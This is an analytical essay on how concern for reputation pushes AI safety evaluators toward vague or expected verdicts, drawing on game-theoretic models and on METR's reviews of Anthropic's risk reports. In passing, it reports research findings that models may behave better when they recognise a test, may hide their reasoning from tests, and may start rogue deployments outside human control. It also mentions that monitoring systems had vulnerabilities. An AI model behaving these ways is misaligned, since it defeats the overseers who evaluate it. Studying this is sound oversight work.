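Evaluators who know how good they are can convey more information. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe an equilibrium in which good experts always report an unexpected finding and poor ones do so only some of the time. In the example, poor evaluators would pass on about one danger signal in five. A warning would then suggest that its sender is good, which would offset the harm to their reputation from a likely false alarm. It would also raise the probability of danger from 1 to about 4.8 per cent.

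Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory in a laboratory with 94 participants. Those playing experts saw the colour of a ball's shell but not of its hidden core, then reported the shell's colour, truthfully or not. In one urn, every shell matched its core, while in another, the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. Other participants saw the report and the core and estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. Experts earned more when that estimate was higher. They could misreport a shell only if its colour pointed to the less likely core.

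In this set-up, honesty can be an equilibrium if the prior on the more likely core is at most 75 per cent. Participants chose to report truthfully 49 per cent of the time when the prior was 60 per cent and 37 per cent when it was 80 per cent. Truthfulness fell as predicted, but misreporting was also common where the theory allows honesty. About 30 per cent of the experts were mostly truthful under both priors, which Meloso and colleagues attribute to a dislike of lying. The participants judging them struggled to tell when experts were misreporting, so real readers may also fail to recognise when a safe-sounding report is untruthful.

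### Evidence that comes in degrees

An evaluator with only two possible findings can misreport only by stating the opposite of what she found. If her evidence is graded, she can distort her report slightly, which makes honesty harder to sustain. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when a graded signal also carries information about the expert's ability, complete honesty is impossible for nearly all prior beliefs and payoffs.

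Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, work out how much survives in one case. In a version with two possible facts, $x$ is 1 if the model is dangerous and −1 if it is safe. The evaluator's signal $s$ runs from −1, the strongest evidence of safety, to 1, the strongest evidence of danger. An evaluator of ability $t$ gets an informative signal with probability $t$ and otherwise a random number, so that the signal has the density

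$$f(s\mid x,t)=\frac{1+s\,t\,x}{2}.$$

If readers believe that her signal was $m$, their estimate of her ability changes in proportion to $mx/(1+mx\bar t)$, where $\bar t$ is the average ability. Suppose that $\bar t$ is one half and that danger and safety are equally likely beforehand. A report of 0.8 then earns her 0.57 if she is right and costs her 1.33 if she is wrong. Her expected gain from reporting $m$ when she has really found $s$ is proportional to

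$$\frac{m\,(s-m)}{1-m^2\bar t^{\,2}}.$$

This is zero if she reports her true finding and positive if she reports anything between 0 and that finding. If she finds 0.8, her best report is about 0.42. Readers who expect this would roughly double her figure. She would then move it even closer to 0, and readers could no longer infer her exact finding from her report.

Broad grades for the strength of the evidence fail too. Suppose readers take "moderate danger" to mean 0.3 on average and "severe danger" to mean 0.8. By the formula, an evaluator who finds 0.7 loses by saying "severe" and gains by saying "moderate", as does anyone else with a finding between 0.3 and 0.8. Only evaluators with findings above 0.8 might still say "severe", so the average finding behind the word would be higher than 0.8. Readers would have to raise their interpretation of it, which would lead more evaluators to stop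 using it, until nobody did.

The evaluator can credibly send at most two messages, one pointing towards danger and one pointing away from it. If the prior probability of danger is 50 per cent, readers who hear "danger" raise it to 62.5 per cent, whether the evaluator's own estimate was 51 or 75 per cent. This loss is moderate, since the two messages keep three quarters of the variance in her estimates. But Ottaviani and Sørensen calculate that, with an average ability of one half, she can say nothing credible unless the prior is between 49.3 and 50.7 per cent. No expert can say anything credible when the prior is below one third or above two thirds, however good her reputation.

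These numbers depend on the formula for the signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen give another signal for which three messages are possible. They also find that when both the unknown quantity and the expert's errors follow bell curves, she can always report whether her finding is above or below what people expected. If she also cares whether readers decide well, the limit of two messages still applies as long as she cares enough about her reputation. The result that she can't be completely honest holds much more generally than the limit of two messages.

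Results that reveal nothing about the evaluator's skill are easier to report honestly. If anyone can run a standard test and get the same score, publishing the score doesn't put her reputation at risk, but publishing her judgement of what it means does. We would therefore expect even an evaluator with no stake in the outcome to report detailed scores alongside coarse judgements, so this pattern can't show whether she is biased or only protecting her reputation.

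### Reporting one after another

Evaluators have a stronger incentive to give the expected answer when they report in turn. Suppose the prior probability of danger is 40 per cent, which is within the range where the evaluators in the two-signal example report honestly. If the first reports "safe", the probability of danger falls to 22 per cent. If the second then finds danger, her estimate only returns to 40 per cent. "Safe" is still the more likely answer, so she reports it, and so does everyone after her. The public would hear eleven reports of "safe" even if the last ten evaluators had all found danger.

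Ottaviani and Sørensen show that learning also stops before readers know the truth when signals are graded. In the example, evaluators who reported simultaneously would all be honest, which is a reason to collect their conclusions before any of them publishes. Rivalry doesn't solve the problem, because an expert who wants to look better than the others still reports exactly as she would alone, provided that the experts' errors are independent and her payoff depends on their actual abilities and not on a ranking of reputations.

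Evaluators' errors are correlated when they share tasks and methods. Valsecchi describes a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which good experts all see the same thing, so agreement looks like a sign of ability. An expert who is wrong alone therefore looks less competent than one who repeats a colleague's mistake and shares the blame.

### When missing a danger costs more

So far, a wrong "safe" has cost the evaluator as much as a wrong "danger". In practice, a missed catastrophe might end her career, while people might soon forget a false alarm. Suppose that missing a danger costs her $K$ times as much as a false alarm. If she puts the probability of danger at $p$, she issues a warning when

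$$pK>1-p.$$

In the two-signal example, $p$ is 2.3 per cent after a danger signal and 0.43 per cent after a safe one.

| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a false alarm | What she reports |
|---|---|
| Less than 42 times | Always "safe" |
| 42 to 231 times | What her tests indicate |
| More than 231 times | Always a warning |

Heavier blame can therefore make experts report honestly again, but too much of it distorts their reports in the opposite direction, and the information is lost again. To set the penalty correctly, a regulator would need to know both the prior and the quality of the tests.

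The phrase "cannot rule it out" makes constant warnings more likely, because a year without incident doesn't contradict it. Suppose a missed danger hurts an evaluator's reputation 50 times as much as a false "danger" verdict. If she can choose only "safe" or "danger", she reports honestly. But if "cannot rule it out" hurts her a fifth as much as "danger" when nothing happens, a missed danger is 250 times as harmful to her as a needless use of the phrase, and she uses it whatever she finds. With graded evidence, she would use it for every model with a risk above 0.4 per cent, including one at 50 per cent.

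A company's own policy may require a "cannot rule out" determination, so the determination alone isn't a sign that the evaluator fears blame. An evaluator who feared blame would use the same phrase for several models even when their private estimates for those models differed widely.

### Avoiding the appearance of bias

An expert may also worry about seeming biased. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) studies an adviser who wants what the decision-maker wants and cares about her reputation only so that people will listen to her later. In his example, a social scientist who isn't racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor policy. If she says so, the policymaker may take her for a racist and discount her future advice, so she recommends affirmative action anyway.

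The same reasoning applies to an evaluator whose readers suspect that she is an alarmist. Suppose that half of evaluators are alarmists who always report danger, and the other half honestly report the results of tests that are right 75 per cent of the time. An evaluator who says "safe" proves that she isn't an alarmist. Saying "danger" hurts her reputation even when she is right. The probability that she is unbiased then falls from 50 to 43 per cent, because alarmists are right about every dangerous model. If she is wrong, it falls to 20 per cent.

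Morris shows that an honest adviser conveys nothing now if future decisions matter enough to her. The damage is limited because this happens only when the present decision is relatively unimportant to her. Concern for reputation also has benefits, because biased advisers moderate their advice and the decision-maker learns something about who is biased. Morris finds that the overall effect can be good or bad.

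Readers may instead suspect an evaluator of favouring the developer who pays her, so an honest evaluator might avoid saying "safe" and be harsher than her evidence warrants to look independent. When readers suspect some advisers of this bias and others of the opposite one, and the evidence comes in degrees, Morris expects messages to cluster in the middle. His argument covers only judgements that the adviser can't prove. If she could show afterwards what she had observed, concern for her reputation would keep her honest.

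### Leaving out the conditions

Experts may also leave conditions out of their advice. "Safe to release unless users can connect it to laboratory equipment" is more useful than "safe to release" if the condition is right. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, points out that the conditional advice also reveals more about the expert. A condition helps only if the expert who chose it is competent, so the outcome of conditional advice tests the expert's competence. In his model, the outcome of simple advice reveals nothing about competence.

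In one of his examples, readers think an expert is 25 per cent likely to be competent. Simple advice is right half the time and leaves that figure unchanged. Conditional advice is right 60 per cent of the time, and it raises the figure to 37.5 per cent when right and lowers it to about 6 per cent when wrong. The average is still 25 per cent, so she will give the conditional advice, which is better, if she values gains and losses of reputation equally. If losses matter more to her, she may prefer to give the simple advice.

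A contract can create this fear of losses. Suppose a client will rehire the expert as long as her reputation is at least 25 per cent. Simple advice guarantees the next contract, while conditional advice carries a 40 per cent chance of losing it. Davies finds that the client can remove the problem either by promising to rehire her even if the advice turns out badly or by making clear that there will be no further contract whatever happens. An AI company or regulator could do either by hiring the evaluator for a fixed term that doesn't depend on how the evaluator's conclusions are received.

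Davies assumes that clients don't know which conditions matter and so can't blame the expert for omitting one. He is thinking of public health advice early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but the assumption also fits new AI systems, because outsiders may not yet know how these systems fail. It fits less well once a company has published the conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold.

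### Readers who choose between experts

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the reader only forms an opinion. A reader who also chooses between experts can reward unexpected reports, which can undo the pull towards the prior. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study a judge who must pick one of two speakers, an expert who knows the truth and a "quack" who knows nothing. Each speaker wants only to be picked. Their main application is a person choosing between the answers of two chatbots.

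In Hörner and Onuchic's model, a judge hears claims from an expert and a quack and must pick out the expert. The truth is a number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. The judge has some evidence, which is never wrong by more than a fixed amount. If it contradicts one speaker, she picks the other. If both claims fit her evidence, they are equally likely to be the expert's, and she must break the tie. If she tossed a coin, the quack would do best to make moderate claims, because her evidence is less likely to contradict them. She can instead favour the more extreme claim by just enough to make the quack indifferent between all claims. The expert then does best by telling the truth.

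If the judge's evidence is accurate to within 0.5, she picks the more extreme of two plausible claims with probability between one half and five sixths, depending on how extreme it is. Overall she identifies the expert 79 per cent of the time, and no other equilibrium or debate procedure would let her do better. Favouring extreme claims doesn't lower her chance of identifying the expert, since she does it only when both speakers are equally credible.

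A regulator commissioning evaluations could use the same rule. When two evaluators disagree and nothing else distinguishes them, the regulator would more often give the next contract to the one whose report was less expected. But the rule requires a judge who wants to find the better evaluator, and a developer choosing its own evaluators may prefer the reassuring one. The rule also requires that the judge have independent evidence and that one evaluator be better than the other, but two AI evaluators could both be good or both be poor.

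### Rare catastrophes and successful warnings

All the models of competence described here assume that somebody can eventually compare a report with the truth, or at least with good evidence of it. This may never be possible for estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose that one evaluator puts a model's yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and another puts it at 2 per cent. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99.9 per cent if the first is right and 98 per cent if the second is. After one such year, a reader who began with even odds would be 50.5 per cent confident in the lower estimate. It would take about 120 years without a catastrophe, or 120 models with independent risks for one year each, to make the lower estimate ten times as likely as the higher one. A single catastrophe would multiply the odds in favour of the higher estimate by 20.

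Evaluators still face this pressure when outcomes are rare, because readers who never learn the truth can judge a report by how well it fits their expectations. In the two-signal example, good evaluators find 89 per cent of models safe and poor ones only 50 per cent. Saying "safe" therefore gives an evaluator a reputation of 0.64 and saying "danger" gives her 0.18, almost the same as she could expect if readers did learn the truth. She also reports honestly only when the prior is exactly 50 per cent, rather than anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent. Readers may look for better signs of competence, such as sound methods, but they need some expertise to recognise them.

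Claims about capabilities are easier to check than estimates of a very small risk of catastrophe. OpenAI settled its doubts about GPT-6 Astra within weeks, and outside testers can often find out whether a released model can do a particular task. A model near a threshold also has a fair chance of being on either side of it, so the evaluator's prior is more likely to fall in the range where honest reports are possible. The theory therefore gives more reason to trust her verdict on what a model can do than her estimate of a very small risk.

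Safeguards cause a different problem. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that a report changes neither the fact nor what the reader can later observe, but a safety warning is meant to change what happens. In the two-signal example with a prior of 50 per cent, an evaluator who receives a danger signal is 70 per cent sure of danger. Normally she would report it, because her expected reputation is 0.50 if she does and 0.31 if she says "safe". But suppose her warning leads the company to add safeguards that prevent every incident, and readers count the quiet year as a false alarm. Warning then leaves her with a reputation of only 0.17, so she does better to say "safe" even though she thinks the model is probably dangerous.

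If readers understand that the safeguards may have prevented an incident, her reputation after the warning stays at 0.50, so she can be honest without damaging it. Companies can help by publishing evidence of what would otherwise have happened, such as records of serious attacks that the safeguards blocked or tests of the unprotected model in a secure setting.

### What one could observe

The most direct test requires both the evaluator's report and her private evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen predict that if readers interpret reports correctly, the reports will be right on average, but the expert's private information will still help predict the outcome. Outsiders rarely see that information, but evaluators could deposit sealed numerical estimates when they publish a verdict, and researchers could open them once the capability question is settled.

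An evaluator who favours the developer wants readers to worry less, whatever they believe, while one who wants a reputation for competence leans towards what her readers expect. If a serious incident raised the prior probability of danger to 80 per cent, the evaluators in the two-signal example would start suppressing findings of safety. Heavier penalties for missed dangers could cause a similar shift, which is one reason to examine credit raters and auditors, who have faced lawsuits over their opinions.

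If concern for reputation shapes reports, evaluators who publish after their colleagues should agree with them more often than those who report simultaneously, even if their private findings differ just as much. Advice should contain more conditions when the adviser's next contract doesn't depend on how the advice turns out. Periodic risk reports might also change too little. Valsecchi describes Prendergast and Stole's finding that experts who act repeatedly on the same question overreact to new information at first, to seem well informed, and underreact later, because a large revision would suggest that they had been wrong before.

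## What outside AI evaluators report and what they leave out

METR is a good test of these theories because it has published a lot about how it works. It often states what a company could remove from its text, and in 2026 it described some of its reasons for withholding information. Readers can also compare a few public statements with what their authors privately knew.

### Who could change the text

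METR has often left some of what it learned out of its reports. In a reply to readers of its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed three redactions: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato added that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

Later that year, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on redactions in an Anthropic report. In the report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a catastrophe. METR read both the full and the redacted version for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether Anthropic's reasons were sound, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's,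 and whether any of them mattered to a disagreement. METR found the cuts reasonable, but it couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist of assumptions.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again using four criteria, and saw five passages that the public version lacked. It did less for the February report's section on automated research, which relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Readers knew the evidence existed but had no outside opinion on whether it needed to stay private.

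For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which came out in May. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

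Stricter terms still applied to some work in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. METR had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but didn't change its conclusions. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write. Readers also can't know how many reviews a company has vetoed unless somebody reveals them.

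Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from the two documents that METR published on 5 November, but METR could say that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

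| Publication | What a company could do to METR's text | What METR disclosed about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company report, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information | Only those that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Misalignment review, 20 October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | That there were none |
| Two documents on automated research, 5 November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether they mattered to the findings |

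### What METR left out in May

Participants in the four-company study could leave unannounced until they approved the release of non-public information. A company could apparently read METR's private report about it and then withdraw. Four companies stayed, but the public can't tell whether others joined and left. This is pooling in the strict sense, because a company that withdrew after bad findings looks the same as one that never took part.

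Suppose 30 per cent of companies have a serious problem. Of ten companies invited to an outside evaluation, five never join, for unrelated reasons, and half of those that join and have a serious problem withdraw. If withdrawals are public, readers know that any company that leaves has a problem. If they are silent, readers can't tell which absent companies withdrew and which never joined, so the probability that an absent company has a problem rises only from 30 to 39 per cent. Silent exit therefore protects the companies with the worst findings. But without it, some companies might have refused to join, and readers would have learned even less.

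In its redaction statement, METR said it noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It acknowledged that companies had removed interesting supporting detail without any note. Readers therefore could not tell whether a passage with no note was complete or lacked something that METR thought less important. A reader with a different question, such as an insurer interested in one company's security, might have disagreed about what was important.

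METR was unusually open about holding back. It wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the study's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety. METR still stands by its conclusions.

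It is good practice to leave out claims that nobody can defend, but weak evidence can still be useful. If several evaluators each withhold a weak result, nobody can combine the results into stronger evidence. METR's omissions count as pooling because readers can't distinguish companies about which it had weak concerns from those about which it had none. METR disclosed in general terms that such concerns existed, but not which companies they involved or how serious they were.

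Leaving out comparisons between companies hurts some readers more than others. If the risk of some incident is 5 per cent at three companies and 25 per cent at a fourth, the average of 10 per cent may be all a legislator needs to decide whether the industry should have inspections. But an inspector who knows just this average and has time to visit only one company has a one in four chance of choosing the riskiest one.

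### Grading the flaws in an argument

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports give more detail than a pass-fail verdict. In the 2025 sabotage review, METR labelled each flaw by its effect on the report's key conclusion. A "minor issue" is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A "significant issue" creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but, in METR's view, doesn't affect the conclusion, while a "critical issue" probably does. METR also rated the reasoning and the evidence behind 16 claims on a similar scale of "sufficient", "non-critical" and "critical", and stated separately whether it agreed with each claim.

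METR gave 31 such ratings, of which 25 were "sufficient", six were "non-critical" and none was "critical". It agreed with 14 of the claims and mostly agreed with the other two, one of which was that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't clearly reveal. This slightly lowered METR's confidence in the overall conclusion, but it still agreed that the risk was low.

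The labels depend on the conclusion, so they measure the size of a flaw only roughly. A flaw that led METR to double its risk estimate from 0.5 to 1 per cent would not be critical if 1 per cent also counted as low. A flaw that raised the estimate to only 0.55 per cent could get the same label. METR partly makes up for this by describing each flaw in words, so readers can judge for themselves how much it matters.

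Rating the evidence and the conclusion separately preserves information that a single verdict would lose. In METR's spring 2026 review of the risk from automated research, a "pass" would have hidden the inadequate evidence, and a "fail" would have suggested that the model was dangerous.

METR's March review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report is also mixed. METR accepted Anthropic's verdict of "very low but not negligible" but called several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might behave better when it recognises a test, and it knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR's confidence rested partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided to release the model, so METR's agreement is weaker support for that decision than it may appear.

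METR also found a way to show readers what a company changed after criticism. An earlier version of its 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, but the final version listed 9 and 3, after Anthropic had fixed some problems and METR had added new ones. A footnote gave the totals, but readers couldn't see the earlier argument. In spring 2026, METR instead published separate reviews of the original and revised text for both reports, and recommended reading the review of the original. This keeps the benefit of private feedback without making the company's first attempt look better than it was.

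### From "plausibly" to a range

METR's main conclusion in May was much vaguer than its labels. METR wrote that the companies' internal AI agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running by themselves without people's knowledge or permission. The executive summary gives no probability for "plausibly", so a reader can't tell whether METR meant 10 or 60 per cent.

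The word "plausible" is especially hard to interpret because it covers three conditions at once. Many people would call a condition plausible whether its probability was 50 or 80 per cent. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three are true is 12.5 per cent when each is 50 per cent likely and 51 per cent when each is 80 per cent likely. The conditions may also be related, since a more capable model might have both better means and more opportunities, and this would raise the combined probability.

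METR had reason to be cautious, because researchers have no established way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, stresses this point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). But deep uncertainty can justify a wide range, and a range such as 5 to 60 per cent would have given readers more information than one adverb did.

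Six months later METR gave such a range for how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

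Anthropic needs about nine months to make what used to be a year's progress at the lower of those limits, 1.3 times the old pace, and four months at the higher, 3 times. A government that takes a year to write a rule would face what used to be 1.3 years' worth of change in the first case and three years' worth in the second.

Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Anthropic adapted it from an index by the research group Epoch AI, and METR published several results from Anthropic's version.

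| Calculation | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, which would make its recent improvement look larger, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, but lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

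METR's estimate lost detail as others reported it. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, keeps the range but calls it a "CI" (confidence interval). That suggests a statistical calculation, but METR was describing which results wouldn't surprise it.

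Readers could check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

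Redaction turns evidence that others could check into something closer to what the theory calls cheap talk. An outsider who distrusts METR can still examine the public benchmark data, but has to take METR's interpretation of the rest on trust. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. The missing evidence therefore may not all point to faster progress.

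### Low risk, but perhaps over the threshold

METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day, covering the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

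The two judgements are compatible. The threshold concerns a doubling in the speed of AI progress, which doesn't cause a catastrophe by itself, and an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. Treating "threshold crossed" as a synonym for "dangerous" would misrepresent METR's conclusion, and so would taking "low risk" to mean that the models were well below the threshold.

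In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the risk report, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

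If Brinsa's account is right, this is the clearest case in METR's record of someone publishing a less precise view than they held privately. The public sentence fits an acceleration of 1.2 just as well as one of 1.97. METR's later verdict of "plausible" is close to what Anthropic had written in private. The public statement was still Anthropic's honest best guess, since its central estimate was below 2. But the missing sentence about exceeding 2 would have shown readers how unsure Anthropic was. That sentence contains no technical detail, so it seems less likely to have helped a competitor than figures on training methods would.

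METR's October data show how little a yes-or-no answer conveys this close to a threshold. If we treat the main estimate of 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above the threshold of 2 is just under 40 per cent. Both "probably not crossed" and "plausibly crossed" accurately describe that probability. The rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 would have required it to treat the threshold as crossed.

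The same week, Anthropic stated in documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that the company had already crossed it. Cotra hadn't worked on the project or seen the unredacted report, so the firmest statement came from someone with less evidence than METR's team. That might mean that individuals speak more freely than organisations. But Cotra was describing November, while METR's review covered July, and the pace may have increased in between.

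### Why METR might hold back

METR's need for access is the best-documented reason for its restraint, because METR itself wrote that its relationships with companies affected its decisions in May. A reader commenting on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them.

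Direct payment is a less likely explanation. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it received free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. With that much funding, METR could probably survive losing any one company's support, but it would find the internal data much harder to replace.

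Concern for reputation could also explain some of what METR left out. An expert who fears looking incompetent would avoid claims that aren't "solidly defensible", because a company might prove them wrong. But a careful scientist with no such fear would avoid them too. If METR demanded as much evidence for flattering claims as for unflattering ones, its caution made the report less detailed but not more favourable to the companies. The only claims METR mentions leaving out are unflattering, which is a reason to suspect a double standard but doesn't prove there was one.

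In the reviews of October 2025, March 2026, May 2026 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. The reputational models predict this kind of agreement when an evaluator speaks second, but a simpler explanation is that the risk was in fact low. Speaking second also affects the wording, because a reviewer who has to decide whether to agree with "very low" may never give their own estimate.

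Other parts of METR's record suggest that it isn't a timid evaluator. It publicly criticised Anthropic's staff survey and how the company counted the answers. METR staff also tested the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, and METR announced in March and October that they had found new vulnerabilities. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. An evaluator that only wanted to confirm its expectations could have published a lower figure. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had already warned that progress was speeding up, so part of METR's audience expected a high figure.

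Confidentiality explains the redactions in the November report better than concern for reputation does. METR stated its conclusion and its range, but Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence. An evaluator protecting its reputation would have wanted to publish that evidence, because it would have helped readers see that the work was sound. A company trying to hide bad news might also have tried to soften the conclusion. Anthropic's reason is plausible for data on training methods and computing power, but outsiders can't check whether it holds for every redaction.

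Real uncertainty explains the width of METR's range, but not the missing evidence or the silent exits. It may also explain part of the difference between May and November. Benchmark progress is easier to quantify than an AI agent's motives, so METR could have become more precise because it was answering an easier question. Its contracts, its access and public interest in AI risk had also changed. It is therefore impossible to isolate the effect of reputation from METR's record.

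A better test would compare METR's private and public judgements. METR wrote private reports for all four companies in the spring study. A trusted researcher who could read them next to the public report could count the findings that were left out and check whether those were mostly unflattering and whether METR had been more definite in private. Confidentiality would be the better explanation if companies removed most of the missing detail, and METR's own caution would be if METR removed it before any company objected.

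In September, Cotra proposed publishing as much of the evidence as possible, so that readers can judge an evaluator by the quality of its investigation rather than by whether its conclusion sounds reasonable. This would weaken the reputational incentive to give the expected answer and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts that complete openness isn't possible. For example, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts it used.

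### Paid evaluators and unanswered findings

Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture creates a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Anthropic pays the firm while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better.

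Accenture therefore risks losing future income, while METR mainly risks losing access. If both examined the same model with the same access and published separately, comparing their reports would help show whether money makes evaluators vaguer. A single pair of reports would prove little, because the two organisations also differ in expertise and in their other business with AI companies.

Evaluators' incentives also depend on what happens after they publish. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and other organisations. From 1,120 findings, they selected 211 adverse ones about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for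 significant risk. For 154 of those (86 per cent), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly credited the finding. Companies may have fixed other problems quietly, so they did not necessarily ignore the remaining 86 per cent of findings. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

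If companies seldom respond in public, an evaluator that publishes a precise and unwelcome finding gets little visible credit and may damage its relationship with the company. That would strengthen the incentive to stay vague. Vague findings could also be a reason companies seldom respond, since they are easier to ignore than findings that identify a specific flaw. The Belfer Center's totals don't separate vague findings from precise ones, and they can't include anything that evaluators chose not to publish.

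## What credit ratings show about coarse grades

Outsiders can rarely tell why an AI evaluator was vague, partly because they have so few evaluations to compare. Credit rating agencies have graded borrowers for more than a century, and researchers can check thousands of their grades against market prices and later defaults.

Agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch study a company's finances, judge how likely it is to default, or fail to pay what it owes on its debt, and publish a letter grade. Moody's scale runs from Aaa, the safest, down to C. Bonds rated Baa3 or above (BBB− at S&P and Fitch) are "investment grade", and everything below is "speculative grade". The probability of default can take any value, but each agency has only about two dozen grades.

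Borrowers usually pay for the grades, and investors read them for free. According to Kovbasyuk (2022), in *Seller-paid Ratings*, the three largest agencies get around 90 per cent of their revenue from borrowers. In an old notice, Moody's said its fees ranged from $1,500 to $1.8 million.

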